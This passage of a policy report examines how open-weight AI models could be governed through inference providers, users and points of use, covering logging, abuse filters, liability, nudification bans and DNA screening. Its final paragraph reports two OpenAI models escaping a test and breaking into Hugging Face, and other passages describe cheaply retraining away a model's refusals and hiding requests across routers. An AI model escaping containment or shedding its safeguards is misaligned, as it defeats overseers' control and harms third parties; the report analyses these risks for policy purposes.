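In the accountant's case, the provider can read the question about the ledger, but its customer is the company that makes the bookkeeping program. That company may send questions from thousands of accountants through one account, and only it knows who asked each one. If the request comes through a router, the provider may not even know which application sent it.

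People can use these gaps to hide. A joint advisory on distillation from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes how Chinese developers copied closed American models. They sent some requests through routing services that automatically disguise information about the user, and others through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also spread their requests over several providers so that no single company would notice the pattern. The advisory is about closed models, but a criminal using an open model could hide in the same way.

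### Which laws already apply?

Few AI laws cover a company that only runs someone else's model. The EU's AI Act regulates the developers of models and the companies that supply or use finished AI systems. A provider that runs an unmodified model for other companies' applications seems to belong to neither group, though it can take on a developer's duties if it retrains the model heavily. The state laws in California and New York also apply to developers.

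General laws still apply to companies that run open models. American providers can't serve people under US sanctions. Online services must report child sexual abuse material if they find it, though they don't have to look for it. European data protection law limits what a provider may do with personal information in a prompt.

China has gone further. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover companies that offer such services to the public, including through an API, regardless of who made the model. They must stop illegal content, act against users who break the law, keep records of what those users did and report them. But unlike most democracies, China also blocks many foreign websites, so its residents can't easily switch to a provider abroad.

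A model's licence can impose duties too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026), new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer could use such an agreement to require providers to monitor for abuse, and could enforce it because large providers are easy to find and sue. The committees, however, see the new terms as a way to make money from customers who now depend on the models.

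### Identity checks and records

All four large vendors in Ansari's survey of inference controls can link a request to a customer's account. Anthropic also collects identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances. A government could make every provider verify the company or person behind each account, at least for accounts above a certain level of spending.

An identity check would be a minor nuisance for a business that spends thousands of dollars a month, but a student who wants to spend $5 on an experiment might give up if asked for a passport. The provider would also have to protect its passport records from thieves. The check would identify only the application company, not the people who use its software. To identify the accountant, the government would have to make the bookkeeping company check its users as well, and eventually millions of people might have to prove who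 they were to use ordinary software.

A less intrusive option is for applications to attach a code to each user's requests. The provider could block a code it linked to abuse, and investigators with a court order could ask the application company whose code it was. None of this would stop people from opening accounts under false names, as the people who copied Anthropic's models did thousands of times.

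Regulators could also require providers to keep records for a minimum period. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI also lets some customers choose to have nothing kept.

Storage is a small expense for a platform of OpenRouter's size. Its 210 trillion tokens a week, at about four bytes each, come to 840 terabytes. Thirty days of that traffic would take up 3,600 terabytes, which would cost about $72,000 a month to store at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte.

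The loss of privacy is a much bigger drawback. Prompts contain clients' accounts, medical questions and unpublished software, so a month of them would be valuable to hackers and to lawyers in unrelated lawsuits. Hospitals and law firms often choose a provider because it keeps nothing. A compromise would be to keep only the account, time, model and number of tokens for most requests, and to save the text only when a filter flags it as suspicious. Investigators could then see that an account had sent three million requests overnight, but usually couldn't read them.

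### Watching for abuse

Many providers already filter requests automatically. A small model called a classifier checks the prompt, the answer or both, and flags anything that appears to break the rules. Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure, and OpenAI offers one free. Google lets customers adjust its filters for four kinds of harm, but not its filter for child sexual abuse material. Google also scans images that customers send to the Anthropic models on its cloud, and Anthropic runs its own checks. A company can evidently monitor a model it did not build.

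A separate filter is especially useful for open-weight models because people can remove a model's own safeguards cheaply. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report describes a test that cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Such retraining doesn't affect a filter that the provider runs outside the model.

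Filtering adds proportionally more computing when the model is smaller. A classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 8% as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion. The same classifier would roughly double the computing for a provider serving an 8-billion-parameter model.

False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are part of an attack, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 95 attack requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Someone would have to read thousands of innocent customers' prompts to find the attacks. If the provider instead blocked everything the filter flagged, it would turn away many legitimate users, particularly security researchers, whose work looks like hacking.

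Governments could also require a provider to report serious incidents, such as a customer using a model to break into a bank. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee say the attackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the requests went through a provider that noticed them, an early report might have warned the other banks. A reporting requirement would not have helped if the attackers ran the model privately, because no provider would have seen the requests.

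Reporting incidents would be a small burden for providers as long as incidents were rare and the law defined them clearly. A vague definition would encourage providers to report every doubtful case, which could include giving the names of customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Refusing some models and proving which one is running

A government could give providers a list of models they must not run. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Extending such a ban to commercial providers would affect far more people.

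Much of the burden would fall on customers. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, though it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

Providers can recognise an exact copy of a listed model from its hash, a short code calculated from the file. But changing even one weight changes the hash, and many customers upload models they have retrained. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. Bot Mutiny quotes the House report as saying that this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model. The report recommends a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. Both would help honest companies comply, but they depend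 on people telling the truth.

A regulator might also want proof that a provider is running the model it claims to run. One method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't secretly change. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights in this area, then signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with the published model's, without seeing any prompts.

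Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support this kind of protection, and Google and Amazon offer versions of it in their clouds. But Ansari found that none of the four vendors offered it through its ordinary model service, and estimates that they could in two or three years. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, would show mathematically which model produced an answer while keeping the weights and the prompt secret, but producing one for the largest models takes far too much computing to be practical.

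Proving which model is running would intrude on customers less than any of the other duties. A protected area can even stop the provider from reading customers' prompts, but the provider then couldn't monitor for abuse unless the filter also ran inside that area.

A cheaper option in the meantime is for inspectors to open ordinary accounts, send test questions and compare the answers with those of the official model. This should expose a provider that had substituted a much weaker model, but might miss one that had slightly retrained the official model.

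### How much of the technology is ready?

Ansari examined 20 ways to govern inference. Monitoring methods collect evidence about what a system is doing, verification methods show whether that evidence is true, and enforcement methods limit what the system can do.

| Type | Methods | In commercial use | Two to three years away | Needs five to ten years of research | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
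| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, as they stood in May 2026, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. A second person rated seven of the methods, picked at random, and agreed with Ansari on five. On the other two, the second rater was one step more cautious. Agreement between the two raters was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Seven methods are too few to make either number very reliable.

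The survey covers large companies in more detail than the specialists that run many of the open models. A provider with a few dozen employees may have good billing records but nobody to review suspicious prompts. "In commercial use" also means only that a company uses the underlying technology for some purpose. For example, vendors publish safety test results, but outsiders have no secure way to check that the results are genuine.

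Most importantly, the high ratings depend on the provider's cooperation. Ansari tested each method against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles: the developer, the provider, the user, and the person who retrains the model. Filtering outputs was adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. No method was adequate against a provider with the skill and resources of a state. A dishonest provider can switch off its filter and alter its logs, so a government would need inspections and penalties as well as these methods.

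### Can providers police their customers as banks do?

In legal theory, a gatekeeper is a business that can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to help the wrongdoer. Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article *Gatekeepers* sets out four conditions for making gatekeepers liable. The table applies them to banks, which must look for money laundering, and to inference providers.

| Kraakman's condition | Banks | Inference providers |
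|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalties fail to deter serious wrongdoing | Yes, since launderers hide behind companies and borders | Yes for foreign hackers, less so for identifiable businesses |
| The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act | Yes, since dirty money is still profitable | Mostly, since the victims are usually strangers |
| The gatekeeper can reliably stop the wrongdoing, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has | Partly, since large sums usually have to pass through some bank | Only if the wrongdoer can't run the model or find another provider |
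| The law can get the gatekeeper to detect wrongdoing at a reasonable cost | Doubtful | Good for known illegal images, poor for hacking |

Compared with banks, the greatest weakness of inference providers as a point of regulation is that people can avoid using them. A drug trafficker who wants to buy a house with cash needs to get the money into the banking system, and almost every country has agreed to similar rules for banks, but a hacker who has downloaded a model never needs to deal with a provider again.

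Even with this advantage, banks have a poor record. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of laundered money, probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that only about a tenth of banks' suspicious transaction reports led to further investigation. Banks risk heavy fines if they miss a crime but usually pay no penalty for reporting too much, so they send investigators huge numbers of weak reports.

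Fines do not always make banks monitor transactions diligently. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving 92% of its transactions, by volume, unmonitored for more than six years. An inference provider with thin margins would be similarly tempted to save money on monitoring.

Seizures understate the benefits, however, because they don't include criminals who gave up because moving the money was too difficult. Investigators also use bank records in many cases that began with other evidence. Records from inference providers could similarly help investigators after an attack, even if the providers rarely spotted one in progress.

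### Making American hosts liable for Chinese models

In 2025, the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked the order, along with several other plans to discourage the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal became public on 20 July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 renewed interest in restrictions.

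A guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws would have been almost impossible to give, because nobody knows how to prove this for a model with trillions of parameters. The House report cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure software when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A provider could run such a model exactly as its developer intended and still pass on the flaw.

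Liability would also have made hosting a poor business. Suppose a provider earns $10 million a year from Chinese models and keeps $2 million as profit. If it faced a 1% chance each year of a $200 million claim, the expected cost would be $2 million a year, equal to its entire profit. Most providers would presumably have dropped the models, so the order could have had much the same effect as a ban.

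It might also have discouraged a relatively safe way of using Chinese models. The House committees acknowledge that running them on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). A customer who couldn't find an American host might have turned to the Chinese developer's own service, unless the government restricted that as well.

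A narrower rule could make a provider liable only if it neglected specific precautions, such as testing a model for known weaknesses or keeping the model separate from other customers' data. Providers could meet that standard and insure against the remaining risk. The rule would do little about flaws that no test reveals.

The administration does not appear to have revived the order, and its voluntary reviews of closed models do not restrict open ones. But on 5 August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) still listed the order among the tools available to the government and called US policy on Chinese models far from resolved. Later that month, Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) argued that neither a ban nor inaction would serve American interests. The House committees have since recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and the riskiest parts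 of critical infrastructure, which would affect particular uses instead of every host.

### Would users run the models themselves?

The main objection to regulating inference providers is that the people governments most want to stop would avoid them by running models themselves. Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Duties on providers have the same weakness. How much this matters depends on how many people already run their own models, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for that.

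Download counts don't show how widely a model is used, because one download may serve a million customers or none, and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. Spending doesn't show it either. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, but told the House committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. OpenRouter's figures cover only traffic that passes through its platform.

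The two companies' accounts do show that businesses run open models on a large scale without buying answers from a developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a service provider's American servers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. These companies may not be typical, because the committees chose them as examples.

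Cost gives a rough idea of who is likely to self-host. The company in Featherless's example would pay $7,592 a month to rent four chips. If an inference provider charged $1 per million tokens, renting the chips would be cheaper only if the company used more than about 7.6 billion tokens a month. At 80,000 exchanges a day, Airbnb's assistant would use 12 billion tokens a month if each exchange took 5,000 tokens. A small accounting firm would probably never come close to 7.6 billion.

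By this reckoning, most small businesses would stay with a provider unless the new duties were very burdensome. Large companies are more likely to run their own models, but they have lawyers, auditors and reputations, and regulators can reach them in other ways. Criminals are the most likely to leave hosting providers. A group that earns millions from ransomware would pay a few thousand dollars a month to keep its prompts private.

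A group that leaves its provider and rents chips to run a model itself is still a cloud company's customer, but a group whose model fits on a gaming card can run it without leaving a customer record. Duties on providers therefore affect the use of dangerous abilities mainly during the months when only large models have them.

Switching to a foreign provider is even easier than self-hosting, because the customer needs no hardware. Besanson (2026) suggests in *The Inference Bottleneck* that routing software may be making it easier to switch between providers. With a router, a developer can send requests to a different country by changing a setting. A bank or hospital might hesitate to send its data to an unfamiliar foreign company, but a fraudster has less reason to hesitate.

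Governments could reduce this movement by applying the same rules to any provider that serves their residents, as the EU often does with technology companies. They could also make routers check which providers they send requests to. A router with American customers has a reason to comply, whereas a small foreign provider that accepts cryptocurrency may not. Agreements between the main countries that host data centres would help more than either measure, though they would take years to negotiate.

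### Small providers would feel the cost most

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. If lawyers, security staff and a system for handling reports cost $2 million a year, a provider with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance. A provider with $10 million in revenue would spend 20%, which could easily exceed its profit.

Banks show a weaker version of the same pattern. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks in 2020 and found that anti-money-laundering rules cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the largest. Banks can also charge customers for many services, while competition has left inference providers less room to raise prices.

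If small providers closed or sold themselves to larger ones, regulators would have fewer companies to supervise, but customers would have less choice and the remaining providers might treat them worse. Besanson models a provider that sells access to AI and also competes with its customers' applications. The provider can win users for its own application by giving those customers slower service, but it loses fees from any who leave. Suppose slower service would add $3 million to the profits from its application. The provider would lose money overall if departing customers took $5 million in fees with them, but it would gain if they had few other providers to choose from and so took only $2 million.

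Besanson had in mind companies such as Google and OpenAI, which control their own models. Customers of an open-weight model are better protected because they can switch to another host and keep using the same model, as long as another host offers it.

Exempting small providers would preserve competition, but criminals would then know which providers to use. A better exemption might depend on the customer. Every provider could keep basic account records and respond to court orders, while stricter identity checks would apply only to customers who used a large model heavily, whatever the provider's size. Shared tools would reduce the cost further. Meta, Google and Nvidia already publish free filtering tools that a small provider can run on its own machines, so it would not have to build one or send its customers' prompts to a competitor.

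## What can be governed at the point of use?

Governments can regulate what a hospital, bank, employer or app store does with AI, whichever model it runs. Cheap models barely weaken these rules, because a bank that switches to a free model still needs its banking licence. But the rules are much less effective against people who run a model at home and need nobody else's help, and many apply only after harm has occurred.

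### Regulating the blender instead of the motor

The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI models to electric motors. A motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't design one that works only in the first two. Ng would therefore regulate the products that use AI models rather than the models themselves.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that the danger of a model's output can depend on information the model doesn't have. For example, a model that writes a polite email to an office worker has no information about whether the sender will attach malware. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely more on defences such as email filters.

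Truth on the Market argues that policy should focus on "the capability layer, where model outputs become action". It suggests that companies selling access to closed models may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent a harm most cheaply. When a business runs a downloaded model itself, no company is selling access, and the least-cost avoider is often the business.

The case for regulating how AI is used is stronger when models are interchangeable. If a bank stops using Claude to assess loan applications and downloads Kimi K3 instead, rules for Anthropic no longer affect its decisions, but rules for lenders still do. A banking regulator can also examine which applicants the bank refused, and this is better evidence of harm than the number of chips the bank has.

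The comparison with motors works less well for the most capable models, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own is already close to a finished weapon, while a motor needs a lot of engineering to become a bomb. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's bans apply to uses and practices, not to technology. However, the Act also places duties on model developers.

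### What the EU's nudification ban prohibits

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude image. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that do this to an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban also covers sexually explicit video and audio, and a separate ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added both bans, excludes cartoons, images of unidentifiable people, and medical uses with the patient's consent.

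The bans bind providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions for each. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce the banned material. It also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get that material without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary photo editor that undresses people on request would therefore need a filter. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make the material.

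The regulation explicitly allows companies to develop models that can produce nudity. Its provisions on how a provider should respond to reported misuse also account for open-source releases, since the provider can't update copies that other people hold. If someone heavily retrains an open image model and sells it as a nudification app, that person becomes the app's provider, and the original developer is probably not responsible.

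The AI Act text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two, but Jarovsky points out that small companies face the lower. An app maker with annual revenue of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000, which might not deter it if most of its income came from nudification.

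The ban also has a gap for private individuals. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban apparently doesn't apply to a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home. Criminal law may still apply. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such images publicly if this is likely to cause serious harm, though they have until June 2027 to comply. Image models are often small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, so the teenager may not need an app.

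### App stores, payment firms and web hosts

The people behind nudification services are often anonymous or abroad, so governments have also pressured the companies that help them reach customers. On the day the EU's ban on nudification apps took effect, the European Commission used a separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

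Apple and Google already prohibit "nudify" apps but have struggled to keep them out of their app stores. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes a test with four accounts set up for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Researchers tried 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps from each search on AI-generated photos of women who don't exist. The stores blocked obvious terms such as "nudify", but the researchers found 135 apps that could undress people or put them in pornographic videos. Parental controls didn't prevent this, partly because both stores base age ratings on what developers tell them.

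The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads combined. Many were face-swapping or video tools with ordinary uses, so this figure doesn't show how many people wanted them for nudification. Apple tightened its rules on such images and on hidden features three days after the researchers asked it for comment. Both stores removed apps, but copies already on the test phones kept working.

Some developers hide what their apps do. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that researchers traced more than 400 apps and websites to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. The apps looked like innocent tools until they were installed. An app store has to test apps again after listing them and watch for developers who return under new names, because a single check before listing can't catch this.

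App stores may work harder at this if they risk liability. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight AI nudify apps and Google five, as TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026) reported. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) notes that Chiu's case rests on payments, not content moderation. That choice may matter because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what others publish on them. California law also covers those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making of such images, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

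Card companies and payment processors can cut off a website that never appears in an app store. In August 2025, 47 US state and territory attorneys general wrote to firms including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, asking them to drop sellers connected to deepfake pornography (NAAG, *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025); Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell urges tech companies*).

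The letter to the payment firms, signed by Coleman and Campbell, the attorneys general of Kentucky and Massachusetts, cites Civitai, a website where people share open image models. Civitai's card processor cut it off in May 2025, and the site banned models that imitate real people the same month. A payment firm influenced which open models a popular site would distribute, without any law about weights. But a payment firm can also drop a lawful business without a hearing, and sellers can switch to cryptocurrency, though they will probably lose some customers.

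Authorities have also taken legal action against nudifier websites. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and by February 2026 it had sued the operators of 22 (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). Ten sites had closed by June 2025, and one company agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025).

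In June 2026, the US Justice Department seized several domains used to publish deepfake nudes (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). New York prosecutors seized 12 more domains in September under a court order. Those sites had sold fake videos of about 1,200 people, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with one victim's complaint and that prosecutors had not charged anyone. The district attorney acknowledged that many similar sites were still running, and called the companies that host them a consequential place to start.

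*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit from the same month, shows how much remains online. It searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found links to deepfake pornography for 50 members, 46 of them women. Fake sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on pages that put a link to a nudification app beside their portrait or biography. For 26 members, Google still returned results from domains that authorities had seized.

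The audit helps explain why earlier EU rules did little, though it predates the ban and so can't show whether the ban works. Those rules mostly apply after a victim finds the material and complains. The strictest cover only very large platforms, while most of the 200 sites are small and many are outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues would require app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They also want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

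Pressure on these companies can make nudification apps harder to find and less profitable. That should reduce casual abuse, much of which depends on easy access to such apps. It won't stop someone who makes images privately and sends them straight to the victim, although that person may be committing blackmail or harassment under existing law.

### A bank that uses a downloaded model

The AI Act also sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Deployers of these systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and usually keep logs for at least six months. They will also have to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. Banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness will first have to assess how it could affect people's rights.

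Under the EU AI Act, when a bank buys a finished credit-scoring program, the software company has the provider's duties, such as testing the program's accuracy and documenting how it works, and the bank has the deployer's. If the bank builds its own scoring system on a downloaded model, it takes on both sets of duties. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't apply to high-risk uses, so the bank can't avoid these duties by choosing an open-source model.

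These rules don't apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the July 2026 regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as lending and recruitment, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Anyone who loses a job opportunity because of a faulty system before December 2027 will have to rely on older laws.

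The regulation also narrowed some rules. AI in a machine no longer counts as a safety component if it only makes the machine more efficient or convenient. Companies that decide their system is not high-risk, even though it falls in a listed area, must still register it in a public database, but with less information. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that this will make such systems hard to track. The European Union answers that companies must still document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request, which may satisfy regulators but does little to help journalists or campaign groups.

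Many older laws apply whichever model a company uses. American lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse someone credit, so a lender that can't explain its model's decision will struggle to comply. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose disease, with exceptions for some tools that only support a doctor's judgement.

Consumer protection law works the same way. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives the example of DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission acted because the service didn't do what the company claimed, and the company paid $193,000. The commission didn't need to regulate the model behind the service.

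How well a law on use works depends on the agency that enforces it. In April 2025, President Trump told US agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Those are the cases that an AI hiring tool seems most likely to cause. Rejected applicants can still sue, but few will know that a model treated them differently.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong?

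Liability law lets victims claim compensation without waiting for a regulator. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages to a passenger who had relied on wrong advice about fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada would presumably have lost whether it had paid for the model or downloaded it.

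The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this principle to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects. A medical device manufacturer therefore has good reason to test an open-weight model carefully, since it may be unable to recover the cost of a claim from the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can usually claim against an importer or another company inside it.

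The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic program could claim under it, but someone wrongly refused a mortgage would have to claim under another law.

Liability is designed to apply after harm occurs, although the threat of a claim can make companies careful beforehand, and insurers may require precautions before they provide cover. It has little effect on people who have no money or can't be found. It works better for injuries that can be traced to one product than for a small harm spread over a million people, few of whom would sue for C$650.

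### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some AI-assisted harms require physical materials that AI can't supply. An open-weight model without its safeguards might explain how to make a dangerous virus, but the user would still need the virus's genetic material, a laboratory and the skill to use it. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. These checks work the same way whether the customer's instructions came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

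Many large DNA suppliers screen their orders voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every American DNA supplier to screen its orders. Britain had issued voluntary guidance, and the European Commission had proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law.

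Tests have found serious weaknesses in suppliers' checks. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had sent them. The researchers were deliberately evading the checks, so their results are little evidence of how often suppliers catch careless buyers. But a group planning an attack would presumably try to evade the checks too.

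AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used open-source protein design tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. Some screening programs missed many of them. After software updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers judged this by computer and didn't make the proteins, so the tests don't show how many of the missed versions would have been harmful.

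The *Science* paper shows that screening software can improve quickly once someone finds a weakness, while the influenza test shows that suppliers' procedures matter too. When screening is voluntary, a buyer can look for the supplier that checks least. If the law required every supplier to screen, and suppliers shared information about suspicious orders, buyers would find it harder to split an order among several companies.

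Screening at DNA suppliers misses the short pieces of DNA that some laboratories make on their own machines, so the machines' manufacturers would need to build in checks. Screening also does nothing about germs taken from nature or stolen from a laboratory, or about chemical weapons.

### Fixing software before attackers reach it

Governments can also make likely targets harder to attack, which requires no control over models or their users. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, relied on the delay before people installed published fixes. Faster updates would protect against such attacks, whether they came from any AI model or a human hacker.

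Official deadlines for fixing security flaws may be too slow when attackers have capable AI models. A 2021 directive from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies two weeks to fix most newly identified flaws that hackers were already exploiting. That deadline was demanding when attackers needed skilled staff to study each fix, but it leaves a lot of time for someone with a capable model. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will place more of the work on manufacturers by requiring them to provide security fixes for products such as routers and smart doorbells, normally for at least five years.

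Open models can help with the repairs. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. In August 2025, the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Truth on the Market notes that DARPA released the systems as open source, and argues that billions of devices can't depend on subscriptions costing $200 a month. Local open models may be the only affordable way to check those devices for phishing and suspicious activity.

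Writing a fix is still easier than getting everyone to install it. Hospitals, for example, may keep using scanners that no longer receive updates, and factories may not want to stop production to install an update. Governments could pay for replacements or require operators to disconnect equipment that nobody can fix, but both are expensive.

Rules for banks can provide similar protection against fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers tricked into making a domestic transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments, whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled the customer. The scheme doesn't cover transfers abroad, so fraudsters may direct victims to foreign accounts.

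This approach doesn't work for every harm. A software company can fix its program, but someone who appears in public can't make photos of their face resistant to nudification.

### Who escapes rules on use?

Criminals can ignore a duty to document their AI system or appoint someone to oversee it. But many still need a bank account to receive stolen money, a website to sell images or a target with outdated software. Governments can act on some of these even if they never identify the model. This approach is least effective against criminals who need none of them, such as a stalker who uses a downloaded model to work out where someone lives from public photos.

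Foreign states are harder to regulate. An EU fine won't deter an intelligence agency that runs an open model on its own chips, though a well-protected network will still be harder for it to break into. A government can also use open models to monitor its own citizens, and then the authority that would enforce any rules is the one causing the harm. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

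Rules on use also take effect too late to prevent harms that happen during development. When two OpenAI models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, no customer was using them, so rules for hospitals, banks and app stores would not have applied. OpenAI was the only company that could have prevented the break-in by controlling the models.
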